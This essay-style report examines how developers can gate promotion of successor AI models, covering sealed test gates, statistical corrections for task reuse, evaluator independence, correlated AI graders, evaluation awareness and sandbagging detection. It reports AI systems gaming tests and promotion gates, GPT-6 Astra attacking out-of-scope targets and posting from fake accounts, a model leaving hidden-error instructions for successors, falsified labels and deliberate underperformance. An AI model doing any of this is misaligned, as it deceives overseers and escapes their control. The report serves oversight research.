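All six models did better with SEAL than without a gate. If the gate made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in 64. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because each model had only three runs and the results varied widely. Doubao's best and worst runs with SEAL were 52 points apart.

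Guo and colleagues also tried rules restricting how an agent could edit its own tests. One let the agent change its tests only by making them stricter, and another required each program to beat a trivial opponent. With either rule, four of the six models ended up worse than with no gate. Under the first rule, an agent can keep adding strict tests for situations that rarely occur in the game.

These comparisons did not hold the number of proposals equal, so some of SEAL's advantage might have come from extra search. In a smaller trial with equal numbers of proposals and four models, the average score was 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 with a gate using the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain came from having a gate that restored the old version after a rejection, and sealing the test added 1.5 points. DeepSeek scored slightly higher with its own tests than with SEAL.

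The effect of revealing the scores also varied. Doubao fell from 35.1 to 12.7 and GPT-5.5 from 15.2 to 8.3, but DeepSeek scored 14.4 either way and Gemini lost only two points. With three runs each, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between models is chance. Secrecy may matter mainly for agents that use the scores.

The sealed test can also let through a change that makes the program worse. In a longer DeepSeek run, the gate accepted a change that raised the score on the sealed cases from 12.7 to 14.2 while performance under the hidden conditions fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, which prevented further damage but left the program at 13.8.

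### REUSE: testing many successors on the same tasks

SEAL limits what the agent learns from each test, but each accept or reject decision still reveals something about the sealed cases. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate how much stronger the evidence has to be when a developer reuses the same tasks. Their method, REUSE, is meant to keep the chance of any false promotion in a whole series below a chosen level, such as 5 percent.

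False promotions can come from three sources. The first is luck in picking the best of several candidates, as with the 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. The second is repetition. If a developer runs a test with a 5 percent error rate in 20 rounds, the chance of at least one error can reach 64 percent. Both problems occur even with new tasks in every round, and statisticians have long had corrections for them. The third source, adaptive dependence, comes from reusing test tasks. The agents learn from earlier decisions, so later candidates may suit those tasks without being better at the work in general.

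REUSE compares a candidate with the incumbent using a paired sign test. It ignores tasks that both models solve or both fail, because those tasks don't help distinguish the models. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of the remaining tasks on average. A and B differed on 61 tasks, and B won 41 of them. The chance of getting at least 41 heads in 61 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.5 percent, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

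It is harder to correct for what the agents learn from earlier promotion decisions. Suppose they submit one candidate per round. Before round 3 there are four possible histories: no promotion, a promotion in round 1, a promotion in round 2, or promotions in both. If the agents learn only these decisions from the sealed tasks, each history leads to a particular candidate that does not otherwise depend on those tasks, and an ordinary sign test is valid for each candidate. REUSE therefore divides the permitted error among the comparisons for every possible history, including histories that do not occur.

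With K candidates per round, a total error level α, and p earlier promotions before round t, each comparison receives an error budget of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)].

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in promotion. By default, REUSE spends half of each budget on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the size of the improvement. If the two models disagree on a fraction d of tasks and there are n tasks, the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is approximately

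√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n).

With one candidate per round, 2,000 tasks, 10 percent disagreement and a total error level of 5 percent, the error allowance δ in round 1 is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and the smallest detectable gain is about 2.3 percentage points. In round 10, after three promotions, there are 84 ways to choose which earlier rounds had the promotions. This gives δ = 0.05/(110 × 20 × 84), or about 0.00000027, and a smallest detectable gain of 4.0 points. The smallest detectable gain therefore less than doubles, although δ shrinks by a factor of about 46,000.

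Few evaluators have 2,000 sealed research tasks, and with 300 the requirement soon becomes hard to meet. In round 1, B must win at least 41 of the 61 disagreements, so its seven-point lead is just enough. If the evaluator promotes B and uses the same tasks for model C, and the models again disagree on 61, C must win 44, a lead of nine points. In round 10, after three promotions, a successor would have to win 51, a lead of almost 14 points. Evaluators would probably do better to write new tasks for each major model and reuse tasks only for the many smaller decisions during development.

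Sun and colleagues give a reason for this strictness. They prove that, for one broad class of rules, agents can force a false promotion if the required evidence grows too slowly. The agents attach a useless change to each small improvement and remember which versions the gate accepts. The useless changes in accepted versions tend to be the ones that happen to suit the test tasks. When the agents combine these changes, the result can pass the gate without being any better. The proof uses scores with more values than pass and fail, so it does not cover every gate.

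Other methods reveal more than REUSE does. The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets a developer ask a series of questions about the same held-out data, each depending on the last answer. It uses ideas from differential privacy, which limits how much an answer can depend on any single example. In the same year, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, which releases a new score on a competition leaderboard only after a significant improvement. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that studies of real benchmarks often find less overfitting from reuse than worst-case theory predicts. A board might therefore accept a somewhat weaker guarantee than REUSE gives, as long as the board states this in the registered rule.

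### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a much simpler problem than building an AI model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed changes to a program that predicts the type of forest at a location from elevation, soil and other data in the Covertype data set. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round, and the researchers did 30 runs with different random seeds for each test set size. They used 50,000 separate examples to check which promotions were real improvements.

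With a test set of 2,000 examples, the results included:

| Method | False promotions | All promotions | Final improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite, which builds on the best-scoring versions | 89 | 429 | 6.72 |
| Promote the best candidate of each round | 75 | 390 | 7.04 |
| Bonferroni, an equal split of the error budget | 0 | 38 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 0 | 97 | 7.02 |

REUSE reduced the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7 percent to zero, with practically no loss in final accuracy compared with promoting the best candidate each round. The similar final accuracy also shows that false promotions did little lasting harm here, because later improvements made up for them. The worst single promotion under the best-of-round method lowered accuracy by 0.89 points. Errors could do much more harm if a promoted model writes training data for its successor.

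The experiment doesn't show that hiding the scores is necessary. The Bonferroni method also made no false promotions, even though the model proposing changes saw the scores. It promoted too few candidates with 2,000 test examples, but with 10,000 its final improvement was 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19.

REUSE also owed part of its progress to screening changes on a separate development set of 20,000 examples. In a later trial with ten new seeds, it consulted the sealed examples only about four times per run. A variant that consulted them in every round averaged one promotion per run with 2,000 examples, compared with about three for the main version. An AI developer would likewise need a large supply of its own tasks for everyday decisions to use the sealed ones so rarely.

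Frontier models are a very different case. A prediction about one patch of forest is either right or wrong and takes almost no effort to check, while a research task can take an agent hours and may itself be faulty. The proposing model in this experiment could change only two settings of a small program at a time, and it could not search the company's storage for the test, as model A's agents might. Sun and colleagues suggest trying coding agents and the later stages of model training next.

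### "Better than" and "not much worse than"

REUSE requires evidence that a candidate is better than the incumbent, whereas SEAL requires only that it not be much worse. SEAL's requirement can be sensible, because a developer may want to promote a model that is cheaper or safer even if it is no better at research, and requiring improvement on every property would rule out most useful changes. But the small losses it permits can add up over successive promotions.

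Suppose the rule allows each promotion to lower the score by up to 5 percent of the incumbent's. After ten promotions, the score could fall to about 60 percent of the original (0.95^10). If model A solved 61 percent of the tasks, the tenth successor could solve fewer than 37 percent, even though every promotion followed the rule.

The board can prevent this by also comparing each successor with a fixed baseline. If every successor must keep at least 95 percent of A's original score, the permitted losses cannot add up to more than 5 percent, apart from measurement error. The evaluator would need to keep A's weights and a working copy of the harness, because comparing a new run with an old score would mix changes in the model with changes in the test.

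Sun and colleagues give another reason for a direct comparison with the starting system. REUSE can add up the lower bounds from individual promotions, but each bound includes a margin for chance, and these margins also add up. In the trial with ten new seeds, the program improved by 6.38 points on average, while the sum of the bounds guaranteed only 0.74. A single comparison between the current and original systems needs only one margin, so it can give a much tighter bound.

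But a fixed baseline can become too easy to meet. If model F solves 80 percent of tasks, a successor that solves 58 percent would still have 95 percent of A's score. The board should also keep the comparison with the incumbent, and it could raise the baseline whenever a successor proves clearly better.

The head of research claimed that B is better than A at research engineering and no more likely to act outside its permissions. The first claim requires a lower bound on B's gain. The second requires an upper bound on any increase in violations, since no finite test can prove that two rates are exactly equal. If A breaks the rules in 12 of 200 runs and B in 14, the measured difference is one percentage point, but the data are compatible with an increase of about five. A board that would accept an increase of at most two points should ask for more runs. A finding of no significant difference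 would be a poor reason to promote B, because a smaller test would be even more likely to produce it.

SEAL's rule compares two averages without such a bound. That is probably good enough for screening many small changes to a game-playing program when the old version is easy to restore. But before model B starts building model C, the board needs to know how large a loss the test could have missed.

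### When staff see the scores

REUSE's guarantee depends on the developer learning nothing from the sealed tasks except which candidates the board promoted. This would be hard in an AI company. The head of research will want to know why B failed, and an answer such as "it did badly on long tasks" reveals more than the decision. Scores may appear in internal messages that model A's agents can read. Evaluators also publish scores, as ARC Prize does for its semi-private games.

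A full score reveals far more than a decision does. On 300 tasks there are 301 possible scores, so nine rounds with one candidate each could produce about 2 × 10²² sequences of scores, but only 512 sequences of decisions. If the error budget had to cover every sequence of scores, a successor could win all 61 disagreements in round 10 and still fail. This is a worst case. The Covertype results suggest that real agents may exploit scores much less, but SEAL's results with Doubao suggest that a board shouldn't rely on that.

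If the tasks are new and B is already frozen, there is little risk in showing the board B's full scores, cheating and failures when it decides whether to promote B. But if staff have seen how B did on the tasks, the evaluator should write new ones for C or accept that the guarantee no longer holds.

If the evaluator wants to reuse the tasks, it could give the board only the decision and withhold the scores until it retires the tasks. In the meantime, the developer would have to debug B with its own test suite. OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the developer's staff would find this frustrating, because OpenAI discovered the effect of the harness settings only by examining a low score. Safety staff would still need details of any dangerous behaviour immediately, and the evaluator could remove the tasks that revealed it from later tests.

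## What makes an evaluator independent

Model B's evaluator writes the sealed tasks, judges which runs count as cheating and tells the promotion board whether B passed. The board can't easily repeat this work, so it has to trust whoever did it. People often call an evaluator independent if the developer neither owns nor pays it. But an unpaid evaluator may have no access to the right model, or may have signed away the right to publish what it finds. For a promotion gate, it helps to divide independence into five parts:

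| Part | An evaluator has it if |
|---|---|
| Money | Its income does not depend on the developer's goodwill or on what it finds |
| Choice of what to test | It decides which risks, tasks and methods to use |
| Access | It can reach the models, records and people it needs to check a claim, for long enough to check it |
| Freedom to publish | It can report what it found, including bad results and the limits of its own work |
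| Independence of error | It is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the developer, the tested model or the other evaluators |

An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but Anthropic could still redact the evidence in its November study. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to keep relations cordial. Some people on the project in question also had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

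SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had very little time to test OpenAI's Astra before its release. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to five business days but SecureBio got only four, so it tested less than it otherwise would have. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, tests with substantial manual work take one to two weeks, and the most thorough can take several weeks. Four days would therefore allow only the lightest tier, even if the evaluator were free to choose its methods.

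Google took part in a test of its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model without being able to see the evaluator's prompts. This protected the test from the developer, but as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out, the collaboration published its method but no score. A promotion board could not have used that test without seeing the score.

### The Forum's minimum conditions

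On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies:

1. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it in a way that depends on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
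2. Each company should take in several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as customers' privacy or security.
4. Companies should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off its funding.
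5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees, except where it would expose customers' or other third parties' data.

The rule on payment permits a fixed fee, which removes the reward for a particular finding. But the evaluator may still want the developer to hire it again for model C, so the condition on retaliation also requires funding that continues after a bad report. If a pool of companies or a government paid B's evaluator, the evaluator would risk less income by reporting harshly on B.

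The letter deals least with whether evaluators' errors are independent. Evaluators with different expertise are less likely to miss the same problems, but the conditions don't require them to use different graders, test environments or suppliers.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much an audit can establish. An auditor at a low level relies heavily on what the company supplies, while one at a high level takes less for granted and examines more of the company. The last column applies the scale to model B:

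| Level | What the auditor sees | What it might conclude about model B |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The system and limited non-public information, mostly as the company presents it | B, in the version supplied, scored 204 out of 300 |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and the company's practices as well as the model | The developer followed its own promotion procedure, as far as its records and staff show |
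| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | The log probably includes every experiment that mattered |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The developer did not hide a failed test or substitute another model |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier models (those less than about a year behind the best). They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An outside audit of B therefore cannot yet rule out determined deception, and a promotion board should not treat an AAL-1 report as if it did. Higher levels would presumably need something like the network taps in Cankaya's design.

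The scale also covers changes after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the developer gives B new tools a week after promotion, a finding about B with the old tools should no longer count.

### What access revealed about GPT-6 Astra

AISI's tests of Astra before its public release show what an evaluator can learn from access that customers don't have. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in a simulated security test, Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task. In 29.2 percent of runs it completed a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people use. The rate was 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities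 to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are supposed to block such activity, were off during the tests, so the 29.2 percent figure is not an estimate for the public product. But testing without the classifiers may be more realistic for a promotion decision if the developer's own agents run without the public safeguards.

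AISI also drew on the model's written reasoning. Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who read only the messages would have seen Astra ask, get an answer and go ahead, which looks much more innocent.

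All of this happened in a simulation. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation, because Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs that its surroundings weren't real. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same outside a simulation. The comparison with Sol is probably more useful to a board than either model's rate alone, because it shows a successor behaving worse than its predecessor on the same test. But part of the gap could come from a difference in how readily the two models recognise a simulation.

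### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Most outside tests take place shortly before release, on the final checkpoint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release. Apollo adds that the Hugging Face incident arose at a much earlier stage of development than these tests cover. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not cover. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive or work against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works within a company with continuing access to its models and records. The argument still seems right for model B, whose promotion is internal and may never involve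 a release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to embed evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would do the same. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner and said Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds.

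OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, and will probably also test the company's monitors. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse those workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

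Apollo's part is the most relevant to successor models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of later models. OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

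By the end of November, most of what the two companies had published about embedded evaluation covered the terms of access. The most substantial result was METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, which did not settle whether any particular model should be promoted.

### Objections and replies

*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. There are good reasons to doubt that it will. Anthropic selected and pays Accenture, and NPR reports that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. If that business is significant, the arrangement breaks the Forum's condition on money. Accenture could lose revenue in both roles if it offends Anthropic. NPR notes that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict.

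Anthropic's reply is partly about urgency. It agrees that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources, and it says there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. It also says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. These points explain why it started with a contract, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic could reduce that conflict now by letting someone else choose the evaluator and publishing the value of Accenture's other business.

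The objection to OpenAI's programme is mainly about access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that evaluators need employees to tell them what they are missing. For model B, the person who knows why three experiments are absent from the report might not be on the list, and staff may have discussed those experiments only in internal messages.

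OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, although it can still withhold it for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and accepts that the terms may satisfy the weaker White House accord, but considers them a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access. This seems fair, since an ordinary employee can speak to colleagues without the company's approval.

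The publication terms, as described by Apollo and quoted by Mowshowitz, are better than a blanket secrecy agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but Apollo can explain how each removal affects what readers can check. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

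A tamper-evident log would make the evaluator less dependent on the developer. Suppose an employee tells B's evaluator that a trial version failed a safety test. Without the log, the evaluator needs the developer to confirm this. If the test is in the log, the evaluator can ask for the entry with an inclusion proof and verify the failure independently.

Fear could also keep employees from talking to evaluators, even when the contract allows it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding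 outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but staff who believe Balesni will probably be more careful around evaluators.

NPR's broadest objection is that evaluators have little power to negotiate. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate the terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. Even without a law, a promotion gate would shift some of that power to evaluators, but only if the board refuses to count a test that the evaluator did not have time to finish.

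### Graders that are wrong together

An evaluator of model B who wants more certainty than one AI grader can give might run five and take the majority view. This helps if the graders make different mistakes, but if all five are versions of model A, they may agree because they have the same blind spot.

Suppose each of two graders wrongly clears a bad run with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide). The probability that both clear the same bad run is

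p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two graders each miss 10 percent of bad runs and their errors are unrelated, 1 percent of bad runs get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, 5.5 percent do, and with a correlation of 1 the second grader is useless. Averaging the scores of n graders whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ reduces random error only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) unrelated graders would. At a correlation of 0.5, five graders are worth about 1.7 unrelated ones, and no number of graders is worth more than two.

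Shared errors are a particular problem when a model grades its successor. In the developer's safety runs, B exceeded its permissions in 14 of 200 runs. Suppose that B also used a stored password without permission in ten other runs, and that A does not flag these because it does the same in its daily work. Five copies of A would all report 14 violations to the board, when the true figure is 24. A grader from another company's family of models might catch the other ten, though it could have learned the same habit from similar training data.

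The evaluator can measure how often two AI graders make errors on the same runs. Human experts could mark a random sample of 200 runs without seeing the AI graders' verdicts. If each grader is wrong on 20 of these and their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on about two. If both are wrong on 15, the second grader adds little. AISI already calibrates its automated graders against scores from human experts. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, partly because of grading errors.

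Test environments can cause the same trouble. The open internet connection in Irregular's environment affected several Claude models at once. A more recent example is Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A faulty router setting had let the models fake connections from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The fault reached the test even though the security company SpecterOps had helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security design.

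AISI disclosed the fault itself, as one would hope from an evaluator free to publish. The error weakens any claim about how well Astra could attack such a network from outside. It weakens the comparison with Sol less, since Sol failed even with the easier start. But if three evaluators had rented the same range, all three would have reported the same inflated result, and a board might have counted them as three confirmations. The board should ask each evaluator which graders, environments and suppliers it used, and count evaluators that share a critical part as one.

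### Three hard cases

| Part | Paid evaluator with full access | Government body with only an interface | Copy of model A as grader, on the evaluator's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No, if the developer chooses and pays it | Yes | Yes, because it has no income |
| Choice of what to test | Depends on the contract | Yes, within what the interface allows | No, it grades what it receives |
| Access | Yes | No | Yes, to the runs it grades |
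| Freedom to publish | Depends on the contract | Usually | The evaluator publishes for it |
| Independence of error | Probably, with its own staff and tools | Probably | No |

A paid evaluator with full access can find missing experiments, read the approvals and check which weights the developer is using. It is a good choice for examining the log, where others can check much of its work against hashes and records, but a worse one for judgements that nobody can repeat, such as whether a borderline run counts as a violation. Most of the financial conflict of interest would go away if the board chose the evaluator and the developer paid a fixed fee in advance.

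A government body that can reach the model only through an interface has little financial reason to please the developer. But it has to send its tasks to the developer's servers, and it can't switch off the safeguards or confirm that B is the model answering. AISI could not have run its test of Astra with such limited access. A serious failure found this way would still be informative because it would show what customers can already reach.

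A copy of model A lacks independence of error as a grader of its successor, model B, because A wrote part of B's training data and may overlook faults it passed on. A definition based only on money and access would still accept it, since the evaluator controls the machine and nobody can bribe or threaten the copy. The evaluator can use the copy to sort transcripts for human readers, provided that someone also reads a random sample of the runs it cleared.

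No single organisation has to supply all five parts. The board could hire an embedded evaluator to check the log, ask a government institute to run the sealed tasks on an isolated copy of B, and have people who work for neither regrade a sample of the runs. Each should reach a verdict before seeing the others', because an evaluator who knows that B passed may check a doubtful run less carefully.

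## What a pass does and does not show about the successor

Suppose the evaluators agree that model B has passed. B beat model A by the registered margin on the sealed tasks, and its rate of ordinary permission violations stayed within the agreed limit. In 300 further safety runs, it never changed training data without permission, which is what the promotion board fears most. The pass alone is not enough to establish four claims that the head of research now makes to the board: that B almost never changes training data without permission, that it will behave in use as it did in the test, that the test has shown its real ability and aims, and that the board can trust the process behind B to build model C.

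### What 300 clean runs allow

If B makes a forbidden change with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean runs, the bound is 1 percent. If B's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day while they build model C, a failure rate of 1 percent would mean 100 forbidden changes a day. The evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

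Runs that resemble one another provide less evidence. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 situations, each in ten slightly different wordings, and B always reacts to a situation in the same way. The evaluator then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10 percent. A grader that misses half of the failures also weakens the result, doubling the bound for 300 independent runs to 2 percent.

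Even a correct bound on a model's failure rate applies only to the conditions tested. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. An evaluator who had used only the prompt with the explanation would have calculated an upper bound of 0.015 percent, about one-eleventh of the 0.17 percent rate without it. Even without the explanation, a test of only 300 runs would have found no falsification about six times in ten.

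In AISI's tests for the same card, stricter wording about internet access cut Astra's attacks on out-of-scope targets from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. Promotion changes far more than the wording of a prompt. B might behave better under the new conditions, but the 300 runs can't show whether it will.

OpenAI tried to get closer to real use by replaying 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agents. It kept each earlier conversation unchanged, let the new model produce the last turn, and had another model simulate the tools. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged no action by either model as part of a broader misaligned plan, which gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the rate of such actions, assuming the monitor would have recognised such a plan. Model B's developer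 could replay the logged work of A's agents in the same way, but a replay of single turns can't show what B would do over weeks of work on model C.

### When the model recognises the test

Sealing hides the content of the tasks, but B may still realise it is being tested. This ability seems to grow as models improve. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental OpenAI training run. The Astra card contains higher figures. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview based on the model's internal signals, which can show awareness the model never states.

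| Model | Where the developer or evaluator looked | Signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same effort setting | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Written reasoning in OpenAI's replayed tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in OpenAI's replayed tasks | 9.6% |
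| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signals in Anthropic's main behaviour tests | About 29% |

The rows come from different tests, so the useful comparisons are between models in the same test. Astra recognised tests more often than its predecessors in both of OpenAI's cases. The replayed tasks also raised much less suspicion than Apollo's scenarios, probably because the replayed tasks came from real work.

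Apollo had three days to test Astra. It concluded that, because the time was so short and Astra was so aware of being tested, the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test. A board that requires a passed test should therefore expect that an honest evaluator will sometimes be unable to reach a verdict.

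A model that says less about being tested may be just as aware of it. Anthropic found less verbalised awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 than in Opus 4.5, but other analyses suggested that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, predicts that later models will get better at making this distinction and mention it less. Results since then are mixed. Anthropic measured significantly more verbalised awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but described awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". Internal signals can reveal some of the awareness that a model doesn't verbalise, although *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that such measurements may detect a prompt's format instead.

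Evaluation awareness matters mainly if it changes how a model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines this in a specially trained model whose reaction to a test shows up as a marker in its output. The marker became more frequent when a line in the prompt stated that the situation was an evaluation, and fell close to zero when the line stated that it was not. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

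An evaluator could therefore tell B that the test is not a test, but this would probably stop working once models learn from published reports that evaluators do this. Researchers can also alter a model's internal signals while it runs, a technique called steering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which steering made a model behave more as it would in deployment. But in the marker experiment, steering worked less well than the prompts.

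A sycophantic model, one that tells people what they want to hear, could also fail a test that seems to invite misbehaviour and still be harmless in use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that some misbehaviour in tests is a performance for researchers who seem to expect it. In the paper's experiments, steering a small open model towards sycophancy raised the model's evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did.

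OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better conduct in the replayed tasks. Astra had 53 percent fewer severe flags than Sol across the full set, and about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This is good evidence that awareness expressed in the written reasoning did not produce the improvement, but it doesn't rule out awareness that the models left out of their reasoning. In another check, Sol saw pairs of transcripts, one real and one replayed by Astra, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the replay 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

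### Low scores on purpose

B needs a high score in the comparison with A, so sandbagging there would only hurt it. But B would have a reason to sandbag if the board were testing whether it is too dangerous to promote. The incumbent, A, takes the same sealed tasks, and if A underperformed, B's lead would look larger than it is.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team trained five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on certain tests, and the other three performed normally but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal signals, but could not train the models. It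 classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models.

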